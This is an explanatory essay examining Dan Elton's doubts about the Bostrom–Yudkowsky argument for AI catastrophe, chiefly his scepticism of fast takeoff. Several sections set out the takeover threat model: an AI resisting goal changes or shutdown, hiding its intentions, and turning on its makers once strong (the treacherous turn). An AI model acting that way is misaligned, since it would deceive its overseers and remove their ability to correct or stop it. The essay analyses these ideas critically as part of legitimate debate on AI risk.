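# Dan Elton's objections to the classic arguments for AI catastrophe

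## Dan Elton and the classic argument for AI catastrophe

The classic argument for AI catastrophe holds that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would probably pursue its own goals, take control of the world's resources, and leave humanity extinct or powerless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended it since the 2000s. Writers call such a danger an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Dan Elton, a scientist and blogger, takes some of the dangers of advanced AI seriously but doubts parts of the argument, in particular the claim that AI would go from human level to far beyond it very quickly.

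Elton did his PhD in molecular dynamics simulation, the computer modelling of how atoms and molecules move. In comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, he cites that work as his reason for thinking that physics is very hard to simulate. He then applied machine learning to chemistry and later to medicine. By 2020 he was working in radiology at the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. His paper *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) draws on a network he had helped train to find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by looking down the spine for the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. The network was brittle, and Elton suspected that it relied on a cruder cue, such as a bright object just above the kidneys.

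Elton also writes the Substack blog *More is Different* and has shared some of its articles on LessWrong, including ones on vaccines in beer and a drug made from pig brains. He has organised AI meetups in Boston, including an evening of short talks at Microsoft New England and an event with the AI researchers Joscha Bach and Rachel St. Clair. His LessWrong profile lists the event with Bach and St. Clair under the question of whether large language models are enough.

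### Elton's writings on AI and its risks

A search turned up no essay in which Elton answers Bostrom or Yudkowsky at length. His views have to come from two papers, two LessWrong posts and a run of comments:

- *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (February 2020). Deep neural networks work by interpolating between their training examples, so the usual tools for explaining them mislead. An AI system should explain its own decisions and warn the user when a case lies outside its training.
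- *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020), from December of that year. Human-like AI needs a way to produce good explanations of the world, and larger neural networks may not supply one.
- *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* (2021), a LessWrong post from about November. It praises the "circuits" approach of Chris Olah and colleagues, who try to work out what the individual neurons and connections in a network compute, and it asks for experiments on whether such work helps anyone predict what a network will do.
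- A LessWrong post on OpenAI's papers about GPT-3 and scaling laws (2020 or later). The scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its data and the computing power behind it. Elton describes "hand-wringing" among AI safety researchers over whether the papers sped up AI, and writes that they gave other researchers a reason to invest in computing power and a clear path to better systems.
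- Comments on other people's LessWrong posts (about 2022). These hold nearly everything Elton has said directly about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

### The argument in five steps

Stripped of detail, the argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend runs as follows.

1. Developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.
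2. The AGI improves itself quickly and becomes a superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.
3. The goals of the superintelligence need not match human goals.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gain power.
5. People cannot stop it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both hold all five claims, but each contributed more to some than to others. Yudkowsky did the most to develop the claim about rapid self-improvement, starting from the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Bostrom gave the claim about goals its standard name, the orthogonality thesis, and did the same for the claim about power, which he called instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky had already argued for the substance of both in the 2000s, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published his own account of power-seeking in 2008. Bostrom's best-known contribution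 to the last step is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Yudkowsky has made the related argument that people would have to get a superintelligence's goals right on the first serious attempt.

The current version of the case is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay that Rob Bensinger mostly wrote and that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reviewed. Unlike Bostrom's book, it is about a particular technology, the large neural networks that companies now train, and it ends by demanding a worldwide halt. *The Problem* treats AGI as close. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of its writing, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

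#### Rapid self-improvement

Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, with a moderate case in between. Other authors draw the line elsewhere, which causes much confusion. The mechanism behind a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement. Riley Harris, summarising a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that each round of self-improvement leaves the system better equipped to carry out the next.

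MIRI argues that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. MIRI also cites narrow systems. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the best, and AlphaGo Zero, starting with no knowledge of the game, passed every human player in three days. These cases show that nothing special happens at the human level, but they are weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve in general, because a Go program can easily play itself millions of times and a chemist cannot run experiments that way.

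#### Goals that differ from ours

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at physics and care only about making paperclips, to use Bostrom's example. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, but this does not establish how likely it is that the machines people actually build will have bad goals.

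MIRI's argument for this starts with how developers make neural networks. They choose a training procedure and a measure of success, and the procedure then shapes the network's internal workings, which nobody designs or fully understands. MIRI argues that the resulting system pursues rough proxies for the training target, and compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but the humans it produced like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI distinguishes the problem of choosing the right goal ("outer alignment") from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all ("inner alignment"), and regards inner alignment as more basic. Passing an ethics test proves little about inner alignment, since a system can know the expected answers without acting on them elsewhere.

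This part of the case relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which is only an analogy. Developers can inspect their systems, choose the training data and retrain, none of which natural selection could do. MIRI grants that deep learning searches much less randomly than evolution does, but bases its argument on a narrower similarity, which is that both find simple solutions that work well enough and build on them.

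#### Reasons to gain power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, illustrates it with a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two become rivals for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

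MIRI illustrates the argument with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not out of hostility. By the same logic, an AI with a long-range aim in the real world would treat people as obstacles if they got in its way, tried to change its goal, or tried to switch it off. It would not need a survival instinct for this, because it could not complete its task once switched off.

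The argument applies only to systems that pursue some aim persistently over a long period. MIRI argues that companies will build such systems because customers want AI that can carry out long projects, and that carrying out a long project in an unpredictable world is nearly the same as pursuing a goal. One of the main ways to reject the argument is to hold that an AI could do long and difficult work without that kind of persistence.

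#### Why people could not stop it

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI acknowledges that they would not necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster, just as a much faster car would not speed up the shopping once the driver reached the store. It answers that fast thinkers would plan the way designers of space probes do, with many simulations and few real tests. How far simulations can replace real tests matters a great deal for Elton's argument, because his doubts about takeoff start from the same bottleneck.

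On this view, a superintelligence would also conceal its intentions until it could act decisively, so good behaviour under testing would be weak evidence of what it intends. MIRI also rejects the hope that an AI would keep people around to trade with, since humans did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. People in the field call an estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe a p(doom). These numbers are less exact than they look. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as suggesting 10 percent over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 percent on another. The essay *varieties of doom* reports that its author used to give 12 percent in private conversation while feeling that "doom" combined several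 different ideas. No figure from Elton has been found.

### Where Elton stands on each step

Elton accepts that people may build AGI but doubts that larger neural networks alone will get them there. He gives his reasons in the December 2020 paper, which borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are "hard to vary". The Greek myth that the seasons follow the sadness of the goddess Demeter is a bad explanation because a storyteller could swap in another god or mood and fit any weather. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, leaves almost nothing to adjust. Hard-to-vary explanations hold in situations nobody has yet observed, and Elton argued that deep learning would never achieve some forms of this generalization. In his earlier work on molecules, a model trained on explosives and propellants had predicted that a sugar would have high explosive energy.

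He then asked how much human intelligence depends on such explanations. If the brain only fits flexible models to large amounts of data, he reasoned, scaling up deep learning should reach the human level, and superintelligence could come fairly soon. If explanations matter too, someone first has to discover how to make a machine produce them. He found evidence for both views. A rough calculation suggested that the senses would need 133 years to deliver enough information to set every synapse in the brain, which is longer than a lifetime but not absurdly so. Against data-fitting alone, a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, about one three-thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3. Elton concluded that perception and movement probably come from data-fitting and that both science and common sense need something more.

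Elton proposed testing explanatory common sense with questions such as what happens to hot sauce after ten successive tenfold dilutions, and noted that GPT-3 still struggled with such questions. Current language models answer them easily, so this part of his argument has aged badly. The paper does allow for this outcome, since it says a superintelligence might work quite differently from a human mind, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

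Elton says little about takeoff, but he finds slower scenarios "more plausible". No statement of his was found for or against the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. He does say he likes the general thrust of "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about gradually losing control of AI.

The nearest he comes to Bostrom's own ground is deception. *Self-explaining AI* cites the treacherous turn and calls deception by highly advanced AI "a highly non-trivial concern". The remedy that Elton proposes there is for much humbler machines. His example is a network that looks at a lung nodule and gives two outputs, a diagnosis and a set of scores for visible features such as texture, which are supposed to explain the diagnosis. Nothing guarantees that the network used those features. Elton therefore suggests a check on the layer where the two outputs branch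 apart:

R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A)

Here Lᵢ is the activity of the i-th unit in that layer, D is the diagnosis, A is one of the features, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high when the same units carry information about both outputs. A high score does not prove that the feature led to the diagnosis, and Elton leaves open whether such methods would be useful for AGI.

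By late 2021 Elton wanted evidence that explanations help people. In the post on circuits, he describes an experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in which 32 students tried to predict a model's behaviour using four explanation methods. Only one method improved their predictions, and only on data in tables. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Elton was writing about ordinary networks, but the result is bad news for anyone who hopes to catch a deceptive AI by reading its explanations.

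| Step | Elton's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI | Accepts that it is possible; doubts that scaling alone is enough | Elton's paper on Deutsch, 2020 |
| AGI improves itself quickly | Doubts | Elton's comments, about 2022 |
| Its goals need not match ours | No statement found | |
| Almost any goal gives it reason to gain power | No statement found | |
| People cannot stop it | No statement found on the step as a whole; accepts that deception is a serious concern | Elton's paper on self-explaining AI, 2020 |

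## Whether AI could improve itself very quickly

Elton openly doubts one step of the classic argument, which is that AI would rapidly improve itself. Defenders of this step expect each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, because a self-improving AI would think much faster from one year to the next, unlike human researchers.

### Bostrom's takeoff relation

Bostrom states the idea as a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on his book, summarises:

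rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Takeoff is fast if optimization power rises steeply while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom expects optimization power to rise for two reasons. First, a system attracts more money and researchers as it approaches the human level. Later it reaches "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, so optimization power grows with its ability. Ordinary tools are a long way from crossover, as the reading-group post illustrates with Google. If Google made its search 10 percent faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

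Recalcitrance might stay low because a project could buy more hardware, a human-level AI could read the internet very quickly, or one missing insight was holding back an otherwise complete system. Yudkowsky emphasizes software more. He pictures an AI that does better computer science than its inventors and gets large gains from computing power it already has or can rent, so it never has to wait for a new chip factory.

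Some of these reserves look smaller than they did in 2014. A participant in the reading group asked why a system wouldn't read most of the internet before reaching the human level, and language models have since developed in that order. Developers have also bought enormous amounts of hardware without waiting for AGI. Better software is now the more plausible route to a fast takeoff.

### How much depends on the returns

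In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky called the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He had already debated rapid self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson, in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

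A toy model shows why the returns matter so much. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = I^k

If the system does all the work on itself and recalcitrance never changes, k is 1. It is below 1 if improvements get harder to find as the system gets smarter, and above 1 if they get easier.

| k | I at time t | I at t = 2 | Time needed for each doubling |
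|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4 | 1.4 times as long as the previous one |
| 1 | eᵗ | 7.4 | Always the same |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | No value: I diverges at t = 1 | Half as long as the previous one |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last row some limit outside the model must constrain growth before t = 1. The model does not specify how long a unit of time is. With k = 2, the whole explosion takes one unit, which could be a day or a decade. A takeoff that is fast in Bostrom's sense therefore needs both good returns and a short first step.

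Nobody has measured k. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the growth assumptions behind such an intelligence explosion lack support, and that the defences by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do not supply it. The criticism is good, but it concerns the burden of proof and does not show that k is low.

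### Which kind of slow takeoff

Elton's preference for slower scenarios is hard to interpret because "slow" has more than one meaning. For Bostrom it means decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest economic change in history, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today.

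Christiano concludes that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner, since weaker AI would already have transformed the economy by the time superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano is treating the arrival date of superintelligence as fixed. He says people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from today.

Elton mentions Christiano with approval right after stating his own preference, but he does not say which definition of "slow" he is using. If it is Christiano's, Elton could expect upheaval within a few years and still call it slow.

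### Chess and biology

Elton gave his reasons most fully in a comment from about 2022 on a LessWrong post whose author tried to define returns on cognitive reinvestment mathematically. The post described a line of AI agents, each of which builds the most capable successor it can in a fixed time. The author wanted to find an upper limit on how much ability could grow from one generation to the next, since such a limit would offer some assurance of safety. The author considered only gains from better designs, not from extra hardware.

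Elton replied that these returns are "probably one of the hardest things in the world to understand scientifically". They depend on both the agent and the problem, so there may be no single curve to find. He compared chess with curing disease. Adding computing power brings some improvement at chess because a computer can simulate the game. Human biology cannot be simulated this way, and people have to run complicated laboratory experiments to understand even a small part of it. More brainpower would not necessarily speed this up unless the AI also had people or robots to do the experiments. Elton allowed that an AI might one day find new insights by reading huge numbers of papers, but he considered it very controversial what sort of system could do this.

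A worked example, which is not Elton's, shows how much a slow stage can matter. Suppose that a share p of a project is laboratory time and the rest is thinking, and that AI makes the thinking s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

If half the project's time is spent in the laboratory, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only 1.98 times faster, and even instant thinking would only double its speed. If a tenth is laboratory time, the same increase in thinking speed makes the project 9.2 times faster. If AI also provided robots that ran the experiments five times faster, the gain in the half-laboratory project would rise from 1.98 to 9.5. Better planning could have a similar effect by making some experiments unnecessary, as MIRI expects very fast thinkers to do.

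Elton made a related point when discussing Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. He wrote that a typical scientific paper takes a trained graduate student about a year, even if it has little value and the equipment is already in place. He did not regard Cicero as a sign that scaling was enough. A team had worked on it for three years with data from 125,300 online games, and Elton thought that a slight change in the rules would probably require retraining the entire system. The time a paper takes is weaker evidence than the biology, because a student spends much of that year reading, programming and writing, which AI can now do far more quickly.

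Elton has cited research suggesting that scaling on current hardware will soon reach a limit, but he expects specialised chips to keep improving. His argument does not rely on a shortage of computing power.

### Predicting takeoff from a curve

Elton also objected to the method. He told the post's author that fitting functions to data is easy, but that a fitted function is of little use in situations unlike those that produced the data, and that takeoff would be such a situation. He said only a mechanistic explanation that had survived repeated tests would be adequate. He had made a similar argument about neural networks in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, his January 2022 post on GPT-3 and scaling. He wrote there that a network trained on points from the curve y = x² can match the curve where it has data but will never learn the rule behind it.

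This objection counts against all confident forecasts. If no curve can predict takeoff, no curve can rule out a fast one, so Elton's own preference has to rest on his judgement about bottlenecks.

The post's author disagreed with him, arguing that people have to state what they had left implicit when they write formal definitions, and that they need a theory to interpret experiments. The author also proposed two kinds of measurement. Researchers could estimate returns from machine learning's past progress on benchmarks, or they could let weak AI systems redesign themselves over many generations and stop before the human level. The author later abandoned the framework, calling it "terrible" and much of its rigour premature. Nobody in the thread challenged the comparison between chess and biology.

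### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In the same comment, Elton pointed to a debate among economists that he thought relevant to takeoff. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Elton took no side, but linked to a critique of their work by the writer Alexey Guzey and to an essay by Holden Karnofsky on why the question matters.

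In Bostrom's terms, Bloom and his colleagues found that recalcitrance rose. Chip density kept doubling anyway because the industry kept adding researchers. A self-improving AI could add researchers by running more copies of itself, so rising recalcitrance alone would not prevent a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff depends on whether effort grows faster than recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rose with the square root of intelligence, for example, k would be 0.5 and each doubling would take longer than the last.

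Elton also says he always points people to *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, though he does not necessarily agree with it. Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability lies in language, tools, books and other people rather than in the brain itself, so a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He also describes science as an existing self-improving system, since it produces the instruments and knowledge that later scientists use. He argues that science has nevertheless advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of people and amount of money devoted to it have grown exponentially.

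Yudkowsky usually answers arguments from history by saying that the design of the human brain stayed the same throughout, so history cannot show what would happen if researchers became more intelligent. This is a fair reply to Chollet's second argument but a weak one to his first, because a more intelligent researcher would still need data and equipment.

### AI research as a special case

The biology example leaves out AI research, the field that matters most for takeoff. An AI would have to do this research to improve itself, and people already do it almost entirely on computers. In that respect, it is closer to chess than to biology.

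AI research only partly resembles biology. Researchers usually have to train a network to find out whether a new design works, and the largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Training therefore slows AI research somewhat as laboratory experiments slow biology. If waiting for experiments took up half of an AI project, the same formula implies that thinking 100 times faster would again make the project only 1.98 times faster. But AI researchers can try many ideas on small networks, and some of their discoveries reduce the computation that training requires, whereas better software can't make cells grow faster.

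Elton's bottleneck is therefore a better argument against instant cures than against rapid progress in software. People who study AI closely still disagree widely about how quickly it could improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. It responds to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject fast takeoff and see no use in trying to picture the world beyond the advanced AI they describe.

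### Whether AI can make discoveries

Elton had another reason for doubt, building on his argument about good explanations. In the GPT-N post he wrote that an AI probably could not be existentially dangerous unless it could find theories that hold beyond the data they were based on. Yudkowsky had told him privately that a larger GPT plus "a few other things" could be that dangerous. Elton thought a larger GPT might be one component of a dangerous AI but doubted that it could produce such theories.

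His best experimental evidence came from Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, who tested neural networks on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. A small network that could in principle represent the rules exactly had not learned them after more than a million random examples. Elton also noted that GPT-3 scored 35 percent on conceptual physics questions where guessing would score 25 percent.

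One commenter answered that networks see far too few examples to interpolate between them directly. The commenter added that if networks instead interpolate in a more abstract, learned space, it is unclear that this limits them in any important way. Others criticised Elton's account of how training favours simple models, and he conceded that parts of it were sloppy.

Later events have favoured the commenters. Elton expected the following year to bring better code completion and incrementally better video-game characters, summaries and translation. By 2026 AI was proving major theorems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said that the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. It is hard to describe work of that quality as filling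 gaps between known examples.

The bottleneck Elton describes should also matter least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. AI's success in mathematics weakens his doubts about whether it can discover anything new, but is poor evidence about how quickly it could cure a disease.

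## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

A common objection to the classic argument is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so there is no scale on which AI could pass people. The objection is based on how uneven abilities can be. An AI that proves major theorems, for example, may still be of little use in a biology laboratory. Elton does not state this objection outright in any of his known comments, but several of them are relevant to it.

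### Why the argument seems to need a scale

People who worry about AI often picture all human intelligence, from the village idiot to the supergenius, as a narrow band on a much longer line. In this picture, AI is still below the band and might jump over it before anyone notices. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* describes this picture and takes it seriously. The picture makes sense only if people and machines belong on the same line.

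Rapid self-improvement also seems to need a scale. Thorstad divides the "singularity hypothesis" into the claims that there is some quantity, that its growth will accelerate, and that this growth will cause a sharp break in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that if intelligence can't be put in a linear order, it can't be what is growing exponentially.

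A claim that intelligence grows exponentially requires units as well as a ranking, and intelligence has no agreed units. Suppose everyone ranked all systems in the same order and gave each a number, I. The logarithm of I would preserve that order, but if I grew exponentially, its logarithm would grow linearly. One way around this is to measure the time between milestones. The number of months between an AI that can do a graduate student's work and one that can do a whole laboratory's work does not depend on the scale used for intelligence.

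The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the objection furthest. According to The New Atlantis, he considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. On his blog, The Technium, he argues that even animal intelligence has no single measure, only many measures of many types of cognition.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls Kelly's side of this dispute pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, while pluralists hold that it is many capacities, each tied to a setting. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Realists say that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem in different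 ways, while pluralists say that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the observer.

The paper acknowledges a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The paper suggests that other properties, such as danger, might then be more useful to study. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to dismiss AI risk on pluralist grounds, since a machine can be dangerous whether or not it can be ranked on a scale of intelligence.

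### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In one of his comments, Elton recommends the measure François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to reach a certain level at chess is less intelligent than a child who reaches it in a few hundred.

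Chollet also gives a formula. Leaving out its weights and averages, the contribution of each task is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond the situations the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge its makers built in, and experience is the information it took in while learning. If two systems master equally difficult tasks, but one needed 2 units of priors and experience and the other 100, the first scores fifty times as high. Chollet defines these terms using the lengths of the shortest computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more of a guide to designing tests than something researchers can apply directly.

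Elton called this "a good direction" and suggested that AGI could mean learning new skills as efficiently as a human does. But he added that being good at many things is obviously important too, and that Chollet's definition is independent of it. This matters for AI risk because a system that learned slowly, from a vast amount of data, could still end up with dangerous skills.

Chollet's measure of intelligence is a single number, and Oldenburg and colleagues place it on the realist side. Elton's remark that the returns to greater intelligence depend on the problem sounds more pluralist. He need not choose between the two views, since their paper treats them as ends of a continuum. The paper also associates realism with worry about superintelligence, but Chollet is an exception because he rejects the intelligence explosion.

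### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to extend a line until it hits something. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because each has its own rule, practice on one should be of limited help with the next. Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers could not train on them.

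Around 2022, Elton noted that AI performed far below the human level on ARC. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a forum post about a 2024 interview, gives an average human score of about 85 percent, which the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted. By the time of the interview, Chollet and a partner had raised the prize for solving ARC to about $1 million.

AI has since largely solved the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Scores at first fell on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports 2025 results for two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Depending on how long it was allowed to reason, o4-mini got 21 or 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, but neither model got more than 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

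A high score is harder to interpret. In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between AI and people. In a later remark quoted by Willison (2025), he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of its kind. In his view, failing it showed an almost total inability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, but passing showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence and gave little indication of how close it was to a human.

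The post on o3 goes further, treating a low score on ARC-AGI-2 as clear evidence against human-level general intelligence and a human-level score as no evidence for it. This cannot be quite right, because if failing the test is evidence against general intelligence, passing it must be at least weak evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model generalizes as well as people do, and a 50 percent chance that it will pass the test. If a failure would lower the 20 percent to 5, a pass has to raise it to 35, because the two new estimates must average out to the original one.

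### Cicero

Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing AI that Meta released in 2022, shows how different skill and learning efficiency can be. Lao Mein (2022), in *Human-level Diplomacy was my fire alarm*, took it as a sign that AGI was near. Cicero made plans, discussed them with other players in English, and revised them in response, well enough to beat the average human. Lao Mein acknowledged that Meta had combined several existing modules without any fundamentally new idea, and found the result more impressive for that reason.

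Elton replied that the way Meta had built Cicero supported the opposite conclusion. Drawing on an overview by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he noted that besides a large collection of human games, the team had needed experts to annotate thousands of preliminary outputs. It then had to generate artificial training data to fix remaining problems, and the part that wrote messages still needed a special filter to remove nonsense. He therefore did not count Cicero as a success for scaling. In Chollet's terms, Cicero was highly skilled but relied on enormous priors and experience.

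Nobody in the thread answered Elton, although two other commenters debated a similar point. Jeff Rose thought Cicero was a surprising result of existing abilities rather than an advance. Eli Tyre asked whether such surprises were evidence that general intelligence might also be a surprising result of existing abilities. Rose thought that was too strong, but agreed that general intelligence might be easier to reach than most people believed.

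Cicero was weak evidence about scaling in either direction. Engineers can nearly always improve a large network by adding hand-built parts, so a successful hybrid does not show that larger networks will still need them. The important test is whether later general systems succeed without those parts.

In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a robotics model made by taking a general model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 could carry out some instructions that the recordings did not cover, such as choosing a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer. This makes it less plausible that each new problem needs its own elaborate system, but RT-2 still needed the robot recordings, so it does not prove that scaling alone was enough.

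### Whether GPT simulates the world

Responding to a LessWrong post that described GPT as a simulator, Elton also doubted that skill with words showed an understanding of the world they describe. He agreed that AGI would probably need to simulate the world in some way, at least for planning. But he had seen examples in which GPT-3 was clearly not simulating the situation in the text, and he asked what experiment could test the post's claim.

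His main evidence was GPT's trouble with arithmetic. GPT had trouble learning even addition, which is very easy to simulate, and it was more accurate at multiplication when the numbers were common in its training data. If a system had learned the rule for multiplication, its accuracy should not depend on how often it had seen a number. Elton also pointed out that people do badly on simple questions about how a moving ball will travel. He thought training was much more likely to produce shortcuts and rules of thumb than a complex simulation.

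One commenter replied that the post had never claimed that GPT simulates real physics. A text contains almost no information about the positions of individual atoms, so a model that predicts text has to work at a more abstract level, inferring things it cannot observe from the words. This answers Elton's point about physics better than his point about arithmetic, because a multiplication problem has no hidden information.

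Later research partly supports Elton. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that researchers who look for a coherent model of the world inside language models tend to find disconnected pieces. One model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. Such shortcuts can be very useful, but a model that relies on them may perform badly when something unusual happens, such as a road closure.

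Given what later models can do, the arithmetic failures seem to have been a poor guide to what would follow. Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the models could not have just remembered the answers. However, Olympiad problems are well defined, as are the major theorems that AI has since proved, and a large part of research is deciding what to ask. These results also don't show whether the models simulate anything. To someone worried about AI risk, that may matter less than how well the models handle problems nobody has prepared them for.

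### Better on every dimension that matters

The main reply to the single-quantity objection is that AI could surpass people even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Cranes and ships are larger than people, although size can be measured in several ways. AGI Friday makes this point using a satirical paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, people vary in all three, and any machine will surely be larger in some ways and smaller in others.

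A little arithmetic shows when the reply works. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition Oldenburg and colleagues use as an example of realism, measure the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ(π)

Here V_μ(π) is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight given to that environment. Suppose there are only two environments, physics calculations and robot control. To use made-up numbers, an AI might score 0.98 in physics and 0.61 in robot control, a person 0.50 and 0.95, and a later AI 0.98 and 0.97.

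| Weight on physics | Weight on the robot | First AI | Later AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Whether the first AI beats the person depends on how much weight each task gets, so there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall. The later AI is better at both tasks, so it ranks higher however they are weighted. Pluralists are right about the first comparison, but that does not make the second meaningless.

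AGI Friday defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find anything that AI does worse than people. This is a demanding standard, and the post concedes that adult humans may not beat chimpanzees at everything. Its better argument is that whatever chimpanzees do better has not helped them. Humans can irrigate deserts and engineer diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. An AI could likewise have this kind of power over people while still being worse than them at some things, because it would need to be ahead only in the abilities that give control over the world.

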